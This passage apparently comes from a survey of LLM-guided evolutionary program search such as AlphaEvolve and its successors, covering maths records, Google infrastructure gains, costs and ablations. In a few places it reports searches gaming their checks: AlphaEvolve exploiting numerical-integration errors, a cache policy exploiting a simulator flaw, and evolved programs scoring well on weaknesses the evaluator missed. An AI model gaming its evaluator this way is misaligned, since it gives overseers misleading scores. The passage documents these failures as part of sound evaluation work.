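AlphaEvolve also failed to match the best known result on a problem that compares the number of sums from a set of integers with the number of differences. That result, an exponent of about 1.27, comes from a simple geometric arrangement in many dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 in a few hours without hints.

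Some failures had more to do with the researchers' inexperience and a poor set-up than with the difficulty of the problem. The first problem they tried was about how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, for every shift up to 1. They had not yet thought of search mode, so they asked AlphaEvolve for functions directly and added a crude search of their own. AlphaEvolve then exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) gave a stronger explicit construction in October 2026, so there was a better result to find.

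### How large the improvements were

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, improving on the previous best of 592. The best known upper bound is 868.

The goal of Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups, *A* and *B*, so that the most common difference *a* − *b* occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, *A* = {1, 2} and *B* = {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while *A* = {1, 4} and *B* = {2, 3} produce every difference only once. As *n* grows, that minimum number of occurrences divided by *n* approaches a constant, and AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on that constant from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

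The table compares such gains with the remaining gap between the best known upper and lower bounds. Ring loading is a routing problem from communication networks, and the arithmetic Kakeya problem is related to the one above. The next part explains the second autocorrelation inequality.

| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Opposite bound | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.15% |
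| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.4% |
| Second autocorrelation, first attempt | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 1 | 6% |
| Ring loading | 1.1 | 1.119 | 1.357 | 7% |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 | 8% |
| Arithmetic Kakeya, one case | 1.6123 | 1.668 | 1.75 | 40% |

A count of 23 improvements gives all of these equal weight. The shares are only a rough guide, because the opposite bound may be far from the true value, but they vary widely, and the two best-known problems have the smallest. Many people have usually tried and failed to beat a famous record, so there may be little left for a search to find.

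Others soon improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for the minimum overlap problem. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which continues to train the language model during the search, lowered the bound to 0.380876, an improvement about 17 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Its best function has 600 pieces and is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's has 95 and is symmetric. Taking the best of 25,600 independent samples also beat AlphaEvolve's bound, so an improvement as large as AlphaEvolve's did not require evolution.

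### The second autocorrelation inequality

The history of this problem shows how quickly a record can change hands, and how the credit for it becomes mixed. Take a function *f* that is never negative, and combine it with itself to get its autoconvolution

$$(f*f)(t) = \int f(x)\,f(t-x)\,dx.$$

The problem asks how close this can come to a flat block, which has one constant height wherever it isn't zero. The measure of flatness is

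$$\frac{\int (f*f)^2}{\left(\int f*f\right)\cdot \max (f*f)},$$

which can never exceed 1. Every function gives a lower bound on the best possible ratio, so this is a natural problem for search. Researchers mostly use step functions, which are constant on each of many equal intervals.

The record ratio before AlphaEvolve was 0.8892. A quick AlphaEvolve experiment found a function with 50 steps and a ratio of 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimization, and Jaech and Joseph reached 0.9414 with 2,399 steps. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists both results among the improvements between AlphaEvolve's two attempts. After seeing Boyer and Li's result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours it was also using gradient-based methods, and it eventually produced a function with 50,000 steps and a ratio of 0.96102.

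*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) raised this to 0.96258. Its system prompts the language model to write three functions instead of a complete search program. One creates a starting solution, one improves a solution, and one disturbs a solution at random. A fixed loop written by people alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps a change only if the result is at least as good.

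The system needed human help to reach the record of 0.96258. Its best unaided run reached 0.9512, which beat the other open systems but not AlphaEvolve. To set the record, the researchers started from AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step function and edited the evolved program by hand. The most important edit let the program use up to 1.6 million steps, after which 15 rounds of disturbing and improving the function were enough to reach the record. The last 0.0016 therefore depended on AlphaEvolve's function, an evolved optimizer and a person's insight that the function needed finer steps.

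A mathematical construction may have settled this problem in November 2026. *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* (2026) defines an explicit step function for every whole number *m* from 2 upwards, and proves a lower bound on its autoconvolution ratio that is slightly below 1 − 1/*m* and approaches 1 as *m* grows. If this is the ratio that the searches were maximizing, as the title suggests, then *m* = 29 already gives about 0.963, more than any of the records above. The best constant would be exactly 1, and an earlier tentative conjecture that it was below 1 would be false. The construction is far outside the range of the searches, because even for *m* = 2 it uses steps numbered above 100 billion.

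Mathematicians have also used theory to improve on AlphaEvolve's result for another problem about sums and differences. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and they soon raised it to 1.1731 by returning to methods closer to the original constructions.

### Zarankiewicz numbers

The Zarankiewicz problem is to find the largest number of 1s that an *m* × *n* table of 0s and 1s can contain if no three rows and three columns intersect in nine 1s. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (May 2026), Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues used OpenEvolve on 51 table sizes, at about $15 to $30 each. The answer was unknown for 44 of them. For three of those, the search found a table that matched the known upper bound, which settled the exact values: 116 for 11 × 21, 121 for 11 × 22 and 132 for 12 × 22. It gave lower bounds for the other 41.

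To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes, so the 41 results had no earlier records to be compared with. The seven sizes with known answers are a better test of quality, and the search found the best table for only four of them. This suggests many of the new lower bounds could be improved too.

Within three months, researchers had improved some of these bounds and proved that others were the best possible. *Seven Exact Finite Zarankiewicz Numbers from a Single 13 x 18 Core* (Hou, 2026) raised three, including the one for 13 × 17 from 106 to 110, and proved that four of the May bounds were optimal. *Exact Zarankiewicz Values On Two Finite Frontier Slices* (Afrasyab, 2026) proved that the bound of 137 for 13 × 22 was also optimal.

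*Five improved lower bounds for Zarankiewicz numbers z(m,n;3,3)* (Saurabh, 2026) raised five more bounds by 1 to 6, with a search that used no language model. The search adds 1s to a table until no more will fit, deletes a few at random, fills the table again, and keeps the best result. Saurabh reports time limits for two of the table sizes, ten minutes each. An autonomous research system chose the sizes and ran the searches, but the search method is standard.

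The system looked for sizes where the published bound was suspiciously low. For example, the May results included a 15 × 18 table with 132 ones. Adding a row of zeros gives a valid 16 × 18 table with the same number of ones, but the bound listed for that size was only 130. Saurabh's search reached 136. The bounds for 13 × 19 and 14 × 19 were also lower than those for 13 × 18 and 14 × 18. Bhan and colleagues had searched each size separately, so a good table for one size did not help with neighbouring sizes.

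They had also discouraged the model from writing programs that relied purely on random search, but three of the seven evolved programs they print use some form of random disturbance and repair, much like Saurabh's method. The language model could evidently write such a procedure, but the search did not find it, or did not use it well enough, where it would have helped most. An exact evaluator guarantees that every reported table is valid, but it does not show whether ten minutes of ordinary local search would have done better.

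### Were the discoveries already within reach?

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Other methods often matched AlphaEvolve's results soon afterwards, which supports the view that those results were already within reach. For example, AlphaEvolve reduced the side length of the smallest hexagon known to hold 11 unit hexagons from 3.9434 to 3.9301. Commercial optimization software then reached 3.9249 without a language model, and Kravatskiy and colleagues reached 3.9245. Another researcher noticed that AlphaEvolve had not made its packing fully symmetric, a refinement that seemed obvious to people.

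The best evidence on the other side comes from unexpected results. In October 2025, a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations (reorderings of a list) for which a certain measure of complexity is large. It produced a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when the length of the list was a power of two. The mathematicians analysed the short version and found that the permutations between each pair formed an enormous high-dimensional cube. One of them, Geordie Williamson, told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been in front of them for 50 years.

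AlphaEvolve also helped correct a mistake in the survey. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the full range of constants for which an inequality about polynomials holds, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out all other constants. The results suggested that the range was larger. The researchers had forgotten to use the condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They turned the new limits into two conjectures, which another mathematician has since proved.

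Both episodes fit the authors' judgement if "within reach" means that experts could follow the result once they saw it, but by that standard hardly any explicit construction could count against the judgement. The claim is easier to test as a prediction about which searches will fail. The record of 592 spheres, which AlphaEvolve beat by one, is a useful case. Kravatskiy and colleagues tried to reproduce the 592-sphere arrangement with Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than the original AlphaEvolve used, and gave it the text of the article that describes the construction. It still took about 20 exchanges, and the intermediate versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. An evolutionary search that scored those versions by the number of spheres would have discarded the idea long before it worked.

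## Evolved programs in data centres, chips and compilers

A scheduling rule for a data centre has to work on jobs that nobody has submitted yet, whereas a valid arrangement of 593 spheres stays valid wherever anyone checks it. The rule's evaluator can test it only on past jobs or in a simulator. Such a program can produce wrong results, or it can produce right ones but be slower or more wasteful than its score suggested.

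### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated job assignment as bin packing with two dimensions, processor capacity and memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that gives each machine a priority for the next job, starting from the function Google already used.

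The evolved rule is very short. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's priority is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The two fractions add up to 2 when *c* = *m* and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of both resources free.

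Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free gets a priority of −3, because *c* and *m* are both 0.5. A machine with 5 processors and 64 GB free gets about −4.56, so the job goes to the first machine. The second machine would have been left with 48 GB of free memory but only one free processor.

The evaluator was a simulator that used historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. The researchers then tested the rule on recent data that the search had not seen, and Google deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The rule cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine because it only ranks machines that Borg has already selected as able to run the job.

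Few evolved programs have passed both a held-out test and a measurement at full scale. The 0.7% figure is Google's own, however, and Google gave no margin of error. People also did much of the work by building the simulator and reducing the problem to one small function. Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning partly because the result performed better, and partly because engineers could read and debug a few lines of code and predict what they would do.

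### Faster kernels and a smaller circuit

A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on an accelerator chip. One kernel used to train Google's Gemini models multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed each version on real TPUs, Google's AI chips.

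The researchers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. With the new heuristic, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' heuristic, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling, a bad heuristic could slow the kernel down but not change the mathematical operation it performed.

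AlphaEvolve had more freedom with FlashAttention, a fast method for the central computation in transformer networks. It edited intermediate code that a compiler had already optimized and that developers don't normally edit by hand. The evaluator compared every version with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The experts' check was important because faulty benchmarks have let broken GPU code pass as fast code. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. These figures are for one configuration of one model, and Novikov and colleagues do not report that Google deployed the new code.

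AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the description of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, to save space and power. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the software that later turns the description into a physical circuit made the same change independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

In a May 2026 impact report, Novikov and colleagues quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that a circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. The earlier white paper had described the circuit change it reported as a simple rewrite. The impact report gives no measurements for the circuit Dean describes, so it is unclear how much it saves or whether it is the one in the white paper.

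### Gemini and its own training time

Gemini models proposed the tiling heuristic that now shortens Gemini's training. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect such loops to become a "virtuous cycle" in which AI improves AI systems and discovery keeps getting faster.

A single saving of 1% is not evidence of such acceleration. Suppose Google uses the saved time to give the next model about 1% more training. For the loop to sustain itself, that extra training has to enable the model to find at least another 1% that it would otherwise have missed. If each model finds only half as much as the last, the successive savings are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they never add up to more than 2%. The white paper reports only one round, and estimating the ratio between successive savings requires at least two.

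Speeding up the kernel can also save only a limited amount of training time. If making it 23% faster saves 1% of training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of that time to begin with. Even a kernel that took no time would save only that 5%, so any further savings would have to come from other parts of training.

The time saved for engineers may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of dedicated engineering. That could speed up research by more than the 1% saving, but people still had to choose the kernel, collect the matrix shapes and set up the evaluator. It would be better evidence of acceleration if successive models found larger and larger savings on comparable targets with the same search budget.

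### Compiler rules

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The work was mainly on inlining, in which a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program smaller or larger, faster or slower, and finding the best set of calls to inline is computationally intractable. LLVM checks that each replacement is legal before it uses the evolved rule to decide whether to make it, so a bad rule can't make the compiled program incorrect.

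The search for an inlining rule that reduces program size started from a rule that never inlines. After a day and a half, its best rule made an internal Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. In another run, the model left the numerical constants open and a conventional tuning program filled them in. That run passed 5% in about five hours, so some of the model's work in the first run was ordinary parameter tuning.

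The rule kept its advantage on four monthly snapshots of the application. On more than ten other programs, it reduced size by 8.79% on average, which is probably the source of the "nearly 9%" saving in the May 2026 impact report. But Google's existing neural network for this task saved 8.52% on the same programs. The evolved rule therefore saved only about a quarter of a percentage point more, although its 143 lines of readable code are also easier to maintain than a neural network inside a compiler.

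Speed was much harder to improve. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting again from a rule that never inlines, stalled when its compiled program was still 2.4% slower than with LLVM's rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, from the same start, had not beaten LLVM after 100 rounds and about a week. It beat LLVM, by 0.61%, only when Chen and colleagues started it from the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, so the successful search also benefited from the earlier run's compute. On another compiler task, register allocation, the best evolved rule was still 0.15% worse than the existing one.

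### Processor caches

A processor's cache holds data for fast access, and when it is full, a replacement policy determines what to discard. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite such policies in ChampSim, a processor simulator. They scored each policy by the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

A full simulation of one benchmark program could take more than 12 hours, so the search used runs of at most 100 million instructions. The researchers then checked the resulting policies on runs of a billion. After 18 days, AlphaEvolve had produced a policy 0.9% faster than the previous best, Mockingjay, on a standard set of benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues estimate that AlphaEvolve developed its policy three to five times faster than people developed earlier ones, but it started from Mockingjay's source code. The longer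 runs used the same 19 benchmarks as the search, so they don't show how well the policy would work on other software.

The gain was larger on recorded workloads from Google's data centres. In two days, AlphaEvolve found a policy 8.2% faster than a simple standard one, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than the simple policy, so its designers evidently had a different kind of software in mind. The researchers assessed AlphaEvolve's policy on the same 11 workloads used in the search, though again with longer runs. As with FunSearch's bin-packing rules, the gain may be specific to those workloads.

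The prompt required designs that engineers could build in hardware with at most 48 KB of storage. The models did not always follow such instructions, and one early policy exploited a flaw in the simulator, so people had to check the final designs by hand. All the speedups were measured in simulation, although the May 2026 impact report lists the two-day result among improvements to Google's AI infrastructure. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) extended the work to prefetching, in which a processor fetches data before a program asks for it.

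### Systems research at Berkeley

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the method on 11 problems in computer systems, mostly with OpenEvolve. Their clearest success was with mixture-of-experts models, which are language models containing many smaller networks called experts. Each piece of text goes to only a few experts, and some receive much more text than others. Software has to spread the experts over the GPUs so that no GPU is overloaded, and redo this when demand changes.

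The starting program, published by the AI company DeepSeek, placed experts one at a time and took about 540 milliseconds. An unpublished program from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's best program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The search used two small Gemini models, with a 168-line simulator as the evaluator. It ran for 300 rounds, took five hours and cost less than $10. Cheng and colleagues describe the program as five times faster than the lab's, which fits these timings, but they list it as twice as fast in their summary table.

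Much of the gain came from replacing slow Python loops with operations on whole tables of numbers. The rest came from assigning experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. With eight experts sorted by load and four GPUs, the first four experts go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the loads are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, every GPU ends up with 9. The lab's program used the same idea, but that program was not public, so the models are unlikely to have copied the idea from there. The zigzag didn't help when it first appeared, and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only once the search used it in several stages of the program, so a search that kept only immediate improvements might have discarded it.

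The other results ranged from clear gains to a loss:

| Task | Result | Rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning models to GPUs | 18.5% cheaper than the published method | 70 | up to $5 |
| Running jobs on cheap cloud machines that can disappear | 7% higher savings than the best published method | 400 | up to $20 |
| Moving data between clouds | matched the best published method | 100 | up to $5 |
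| Ordering database transactions as they arrive | rediscovered the published method | 100 | up to $20 |
| Compressing a neural network | similar size, 14.2% worse at prediction | 200 | up to $20 |

The costs exclude the hours or days people spent on prompts and evaluators. The transaction result probably came from a published paper in the model's training data. For the cheap cloud machines, the search used 30% of the test cases and the researchers reported the average over all of them, so the test was only partly held out. *Let the Barbarians In*, a SIGOPS follow-up with three search systems and ten problems, reports a 13-fold speedup in load balancing.

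In *AIChilles*, an outside group (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for valid workloads on which evolved programs did worse than the human-written originals. They examined 30 programs from three search systems on five tasks, including load balancing and assigning models to GPUs, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. Of these, 25 were longer running times, 11 were higher memory use, seven were crashes or invalid results, and six were worse solutions.

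One program for assigning models to GPUs had grown from 45 lines to 456. It scored better on the benchmark, but its running time rose much faster as GPUs were added, which could leave a busy system waiting for a new plan. Zhou and colleagues deliberately looked for bad cases, so their count doesn't show how often users would run into them. When they penalized these weaknesses during the search, the final programs avoided them but lost part of their advantage, and some were close to the human original. Some of the original gains had evidently depended on weaknesses that the evaluator did not measure.

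Simulators need similar scrutiny. *SIRIS* (2026) points out that a simulator's results also determine which designs the search explores next, so an error can steer the whole run. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) began with a simulator that copied the structure of part of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and assumed that policies evolved in it would transfer to the real system. The team later concluded that it had to calibrate the simulator against several policies running in the real database. It also added delays to the score and tested the best evolved policies in PostgreSQL itself.

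### Commercial release

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025. It opened the service to all cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Customers can run the evaluator on their own computers. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises against using the service for problems such as linear programming, because existing exact methods will probably do better.

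Some customers report much larger gains than Google's 0.7%. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a training pipeline after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, and Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, cut running time by more than 90% on benchmark data. These percentages depend heavily on how good the original code was, so they don't show that the search was more intensive or effective for Kinaxis than for Google. Customers still do much of the work. A director at the software company JetBrains said that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

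InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that all the performance figures in the announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe work at 16 organizations, but not how many others tried the service and got nothing useful. The white paper likewise presents four engineering successes but doesn't list everything that was attempted. A company deciding whether to use AlphaEvolve therefore can't estimate its chances of success from these reports.

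## How results change with the model and the amount of compute

If search can substitute for a stronger model, a weak model should produce equally good results when it gets more attempts. Developers have tested this with ablations, experiments in which they remove or replace one part of a system and compare the results.

### FunSearch with different models

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on a symmetric admissible set from the cap set work. The complete set has 3,003 strings. With Codey as the base model, two of five runs completed the set. With StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, none of the five did, though it still found sets large enough to beat the best capacity bound from before FunSearch. These counts are weak evidence that Codey was better, because if the two models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both would be Codey runs 22%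 of the time.

Novikov and colleagues later wrote that FunSearch gained no benefit from larger models. FunSearch's supplement does not test that claim directly, because it compares only these two language models and gives a size only for StarCoder. It supports the weaker conclusion that FunSearch still works with a different model, as long as that model writes code well enough.

Removing the language model altogether made a much clearer difference. The researchers replaced Codey with random edits, such as inserting an operation or changing one of its arguments. After more than 50 million programs, every run had levelled off at least 240 strings short of the complete set. Codey's best run was 75 short after about 89,000 programs, so random edits did worse even with more than 500 times as many attempts. The researchers tried to design random edits that could reproduce FunSearch's best programs,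 but they kept finding operations that the edits could not produce.

Still, random edits did better than the researchers expected, which they attribute to the rest of the system. Removing the evolution or the skeleton made the results much worse. With a single island, FunSearch found large sets but never a complete one.

An experiment with two million samples cost an estimated $800 to $1,400, including the processors that ran the evaluator. At that rate, a run of a million samples would cost $400 to $700. One in 35 cap set runs reached 512 points, so each success would have cost roughly $14,000 to $25,000.

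### AlphaEvolve's ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on the tensor decompositions behind its matrix multiplication algorithms. They also tested two of these versions on kissing numbers.

| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | every prompt used the same starting program | both |
| No context | prompts left out the added information about the problem | both |
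| No meta-prompts | the model no longer wrote evolving instructions for itself | tensors |
| No full-file evolution | only the function that measures the error could change | tensors |
| Small model only | one small model replaced the mixture of two | tensors |

Novikov and colleagues ran each version with three random seeds and plotted its score against the share of the compute budget it had used. They report that every change made the results significantly worse.

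Without evolution, the whole budget went to single edits to the starting program, which did worse than edits that built on one another. The theory of retained progress predicts this for a graded score. The result is only partial evidence of what the starting program could have achieved by itself, because it doesn't show how well that program would have done with carefully tuned settings.

The small-model result is harder to interpret. Using only the small model removes both the stronger model and some variety, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The score combines many matrix sizes, so it does not show whether the small model could have found the 48-multiplication algorithm. The curves also stop at the full system's budget. A small model that is behind at that point might catch up with ten times as many calls, or it might never catch up.

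### Why model size mattered more for AlphaEvolve

FunSearch left little room for a more capable model to do better, because the model only filled in a short function inside a human-written skeleton. AlphaEvolve's models edit whole files and receive much fuller prompts, so a better model has more ways to improve the result.

The cost of evaluation matters too. If a model call costs *c*, an evaluation costs *e*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of the next improvement is

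$$\frac{c+e}{p}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical cheap model costs 1 cent per call and finds an improvement once in 200 attempts, while a strong one costs 20 cents and finds one once in 100. If evaluation is free, each improvement costs $2 with the cheap model and $20 with the strong one. If each evaluation costs $1, the totals are $202 and $120. This is why it makes sense to take many cheap samples when evaluation is quick, as in FunSearch, and to use fewer, better proposals when evaluation is slow and therefore expensive.

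### Threads, prices and mixed models

Georgiev and colleagues measured some of these trade-offs by running AlphaEvolve on one autocorrelation inequality with 2, 5, 10 or 20 parallel threads. They averaged over 100 experiments at the lowest thread count and 10 at the highest. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound much sooner than with two, but used more model calls in total.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose every thread works on the same program and has a one in five chance of improving it in each round. Two threads need about 2.8 rounds on average to find an improvement, or 5.6 calls. Twenty threads almost always find one in the first round, but use about 20 calls. If the chance is one in a thousand, twenty threads waste hardly any calls, because they rarely find two improvements in the same round. Parallel search should therefore waste the most calls at the start,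 when improvements are easy to find.

They also compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token (a token is a short piece of text). The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to do as well, so it was about 7 to 15 times cheaper overall if its calls were about as long as the expensive model's. Running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, at a few dollars in total. That figure excludes the cost of running the evaluator, which grows in proportion to the number of calls.

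The cheap model tended to fall further behind on harder problems. On Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. The few-dollar result came from a problem that Georgiev and colleagues call simple, the kind that suits cheap models.

Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. The researchers suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but add variety because they differ from a stronger model's. This is consistent with the argument for using islands and other methods to keep a population diverse.

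*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, with 300 proposals per run. Models that proposed more unusual solutions did not do better overall. Unusual proposals helped only while the search stayed close to good solutions.

The same study found that a model's ability without search only partly predicted its final result. Some models with nearly identical starting scores finished far apart. How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results. That is partly true by definition, since a run reaches its final score through those improvements. But it shows that answering well once and improving an existing answer are somewhat different skills, and some cheaper models are better at improving answers. The models were mostly from 2023 to 2025,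 so the ranking is out of date.

### Records for a few dollars

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, September 2026) reported ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a square. The system ran overnight on a home computer and used $27.72 of model calls, but the model was Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest of 2026.

Breaking the records did not require the language model either. Sander's starting program, a conventional optimizer that tries many random starting points, beat all ten before the loop made its first model call. Some of the old records were poor. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, less than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. Adding a few more tiny circles would have beaten the old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles. The system did not beat the records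 for 26 and 32 circles, the two sizes that other program searches have often tackled.

The loop improved on the starting program by about 1%, raising the total of the radii across all 12 sizes from 59.39 to 59.98. The first $4.96 of spending produced nearly all of that gain, and the remaining $22.76 added only 0.02.

*FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cuts spending by having a strong model plan changes and a cheaper one write the code. With two versions of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, it reached 2.635990 on the 26-circle problem for $0.55. With a more expensive pair of OpenAI models, it reached 2.635996 for $1.68. Both scores are higher than AlphaEvolve's later result of 2.635983, but a small part of the $1.68 score comes from enlarging circles within the evaluator's tolerance for rounding errors, so it is not clear evidence of a better arrangement.

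Dividing the labour improved results at a fixed price. With $1 per run, OpenEvolve averaged 2.555 using GLM-5.3 alone, while the planning and coding pair averaged 2.635. The better choice of model also depended on the task. OpenEvolve packed circles better with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a $2 budget, but it did better with GLM-5.3 and a $1 budget on a problem about placing 13 points so that no three form a very small triangle.

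### Small models that learn during the search

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover obtained records with much smaller models than AlphaEvolve's competitors usually use. But both also train the model during the search, using the scores of its programs as rewards, so in their best results both search and training make up for the weak starting model.

*ThetaEvolve* also reports runs without training, so we can separate the two effects. The table gives scores on the 26-circle problem for models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, from three runs in each setting.

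| Model | Training | Programs per run | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | no | 102,400 | 2.027 | 2.134 |
| 1.5 billion | no | 307,200 | 2.099 | 2.249 |
| 1.5 billion | yes | 102,400 | 2.350 | 2.523 |
| 8 billion | no | 33,280 | 2.63542 | 2.63598 |
| 8 billion | no | 51,200 | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| 8 billion | yes | 33,280 | 2.63598 | 2.63599 |

The larger model, though still small, reached the circle-packing record through search alone, without any training. Its result beat AlphaEvolve's original 2.63586 even after a correction for the evaluator's tolerance. ThetaEvolve set its other record, on the first autocorrelation inequality, by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution and improving it by about 0.00003. Without that solution, the same model reached 1.5068, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.5032 (lower is better).

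The smaller model did far worse. Tripling the number of programs raised its average by only 0.07, and no run reached the 2.541 of a simple hand-made packing. If every further tripling added another 0.07, an average run would need about 250 million programs to match that packing. The models also differ in training, so size may not explain the whole gap.

TTT-Discover used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, at a cost of around $500 for 25,600 attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* includes an especially useful ablation on a GPU kernel, with and without training and with and without building on earlier kernels. These are the running times of the best kernels, in microseconds:

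| | Each attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trains during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier attempts made the kernel 2.6 times as fast without training, but the search beat the best human kernel, which took 1,371 microseconds, only when it also used training. Training alone made the kernel almost no faster. Similarly, in ThetaEvolve, training that always restarted from the initial program did worse than the ordinary loop without training. A model can learn only from the programs it generates, and it finds good ones mainly by building on earlier ones.

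Model size still mattered with training. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 with the large model and 0.380932 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's result was slightly worse than the human record from before AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve reached 0.380965 with the large model and no training, but the comparison is unfair to OpenEvolve because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer.

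### Flat curves and ceilings

Most of these searches gain less from each additional dollar or program, as predicted, but a flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit. Very different systems stop improving near 2.63598 on the 26-circle problem, so their packings may be close to the best possible. FunSearch's best run on the 3,003-string set gained little for a long time, then completed the set after another 1.6 million calls. ThetaEvolve's small model raised its average score on a matrix-determinant problem from 0.33 to 0.49 when its budget was tripled, with no sign of a plateau.

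The design of the search can also cause a plateau. In *ThetaEvolve*, a search with a database limited to 70 programs progressed faster at first, but hardly improved after generating about 20,000 programs. With the same model and a database of 10,000 programs, the search kept improving for longer.

Results also depend on how the budget is divided. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared many short runs with a few long ones. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst in a single run ranked best with forty runs. On another, the usual long runs used up calls that would have raised the score more in new runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) moves calls between parallel searches as results arrive, which improved the average best score by 12.3% over the strongest fixed arrangement. The model and prompts stayed the same, so a curve from one arrangement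 can understate what more compute would achieve.

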